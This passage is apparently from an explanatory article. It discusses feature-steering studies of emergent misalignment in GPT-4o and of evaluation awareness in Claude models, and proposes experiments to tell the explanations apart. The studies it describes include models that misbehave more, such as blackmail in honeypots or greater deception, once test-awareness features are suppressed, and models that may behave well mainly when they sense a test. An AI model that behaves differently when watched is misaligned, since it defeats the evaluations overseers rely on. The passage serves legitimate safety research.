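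OpenAI then subtracted these features from the original GPT-4o. Many of the features that had best restored good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour, but the misaligned persona features could do both. OpenAI infers from this difference that the misaligned personas drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

If pushing an assistant feature below zero barely misaligns the original model, losing that feature is probably not sufficient to cause misalignment. The loss might still contribute once a misaligned persona is active, as under the AND rule.

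The success of restoration is harder to interpret. Strengthening the assistant persona feature makes answers clear, neutral and practical, according to the model that compared them. A strong enough push towards that style could override malice even if its cause never affected the feature. The edit also adds the feature at full strength throughout the conversation, although the feature is normally strongest at one marker.

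A closer test would adapt Che and Li's removal and installation edits by swapping the feature's strength between two models instead of between two inputs. On the same text, the feature has strength f in the original model and f′ in the misaligned one.

| Edit | What a large effect would support |
|---|---|
| Set f′ back to f in the misaligned model | The change in the feature is necessary for the misalignment |
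| Raise or lower f to f′ in the original model | The change in the feature is sufficient for misalignment |

If the toxic persona feature rose from 2 to 12, the first edit would remove 10, while steering might remove 40. Both edits could also cover all the affected features at once. This matters because training weakened the assistant features and strengthened the misaligned ones.

The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants to repair a model. OpenAI proposes suppressing the misaligned features or restoring the assistant features, and either could work even if it doesn't reverse the change that caused the misalignment. OpenAI also reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to zero with ordinary training on only 120 examples of secure code.

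### Suppressing signs of a test

Anthropic researchers steer features to find out whether a model that behaves well in a safety test would also do so in real use. A model's activations may distinguish tests from ordinary conversations, and the model may behave better when they indicate a test. Anthropic calls this evaluation awareness, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects of suppressing it in honeypots (scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving) and in longer audits.

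Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over the model's training. They were active on a set of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* also describes the method as steering along SAE features. This raises the same problem as OpenAI's edit, because steering can push a feature's activation past zero.

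The names of the features suggest that they could also be active outside tests, since a real fraudulent email is also suspicious content. If a feature helps the model recognise fraud, suppressing it could make the model easier to deceive in real use as well as in tests. An increase in bad behaviour would then result from the model's reduced ability to recognise fraud, and would not mean that the model had behaved well only because of the test.

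Anthropic raised a similar possibility for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the system card passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic inferred that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in deployment than in tests. But it added that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the same protection would operate in deployment.

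Zvi says this should not be difficult to check. One way would be to repeat the suppression on real conversations with requests similar to those in the tests.

| Explanation | Unedited model in real use | Effect of suppression in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well because it detects a test | Worse than in tests | Little further change |
| The features help it recognise misuse | About as good as in tests | Worse |
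| The edit causes general damage | About as good as in tests | Worse, and so does suppressing other active features |

All three explanations predict worse behaviour when the edit is applied during a test, so the usual experiment cannot distinguish between them. Testing the third explanation also requires matched controls, like those in the in-context learning experiments. The real conversations would have to resemble the tests closely, because people may ask for different things in deployment.

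A small effect is ambiguous too. According to Zvi, steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but its unspoken awareness of being tested changed little in some measurements. Other features may still carry that information, and refitting a probe, as Jiang did, would help show whether they do.

Longform's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the card, reports that suppressing test awareness increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. Opus 4.7's behaviour might depend more on signs of a test. The edit could also have been stronger, or the features could have captured more of the concept, because the same steering strength may not have the same effect in two models.

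In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, did not always express substantial evaluation awareness in words, so counting its references to tests would underestimate that awareness.
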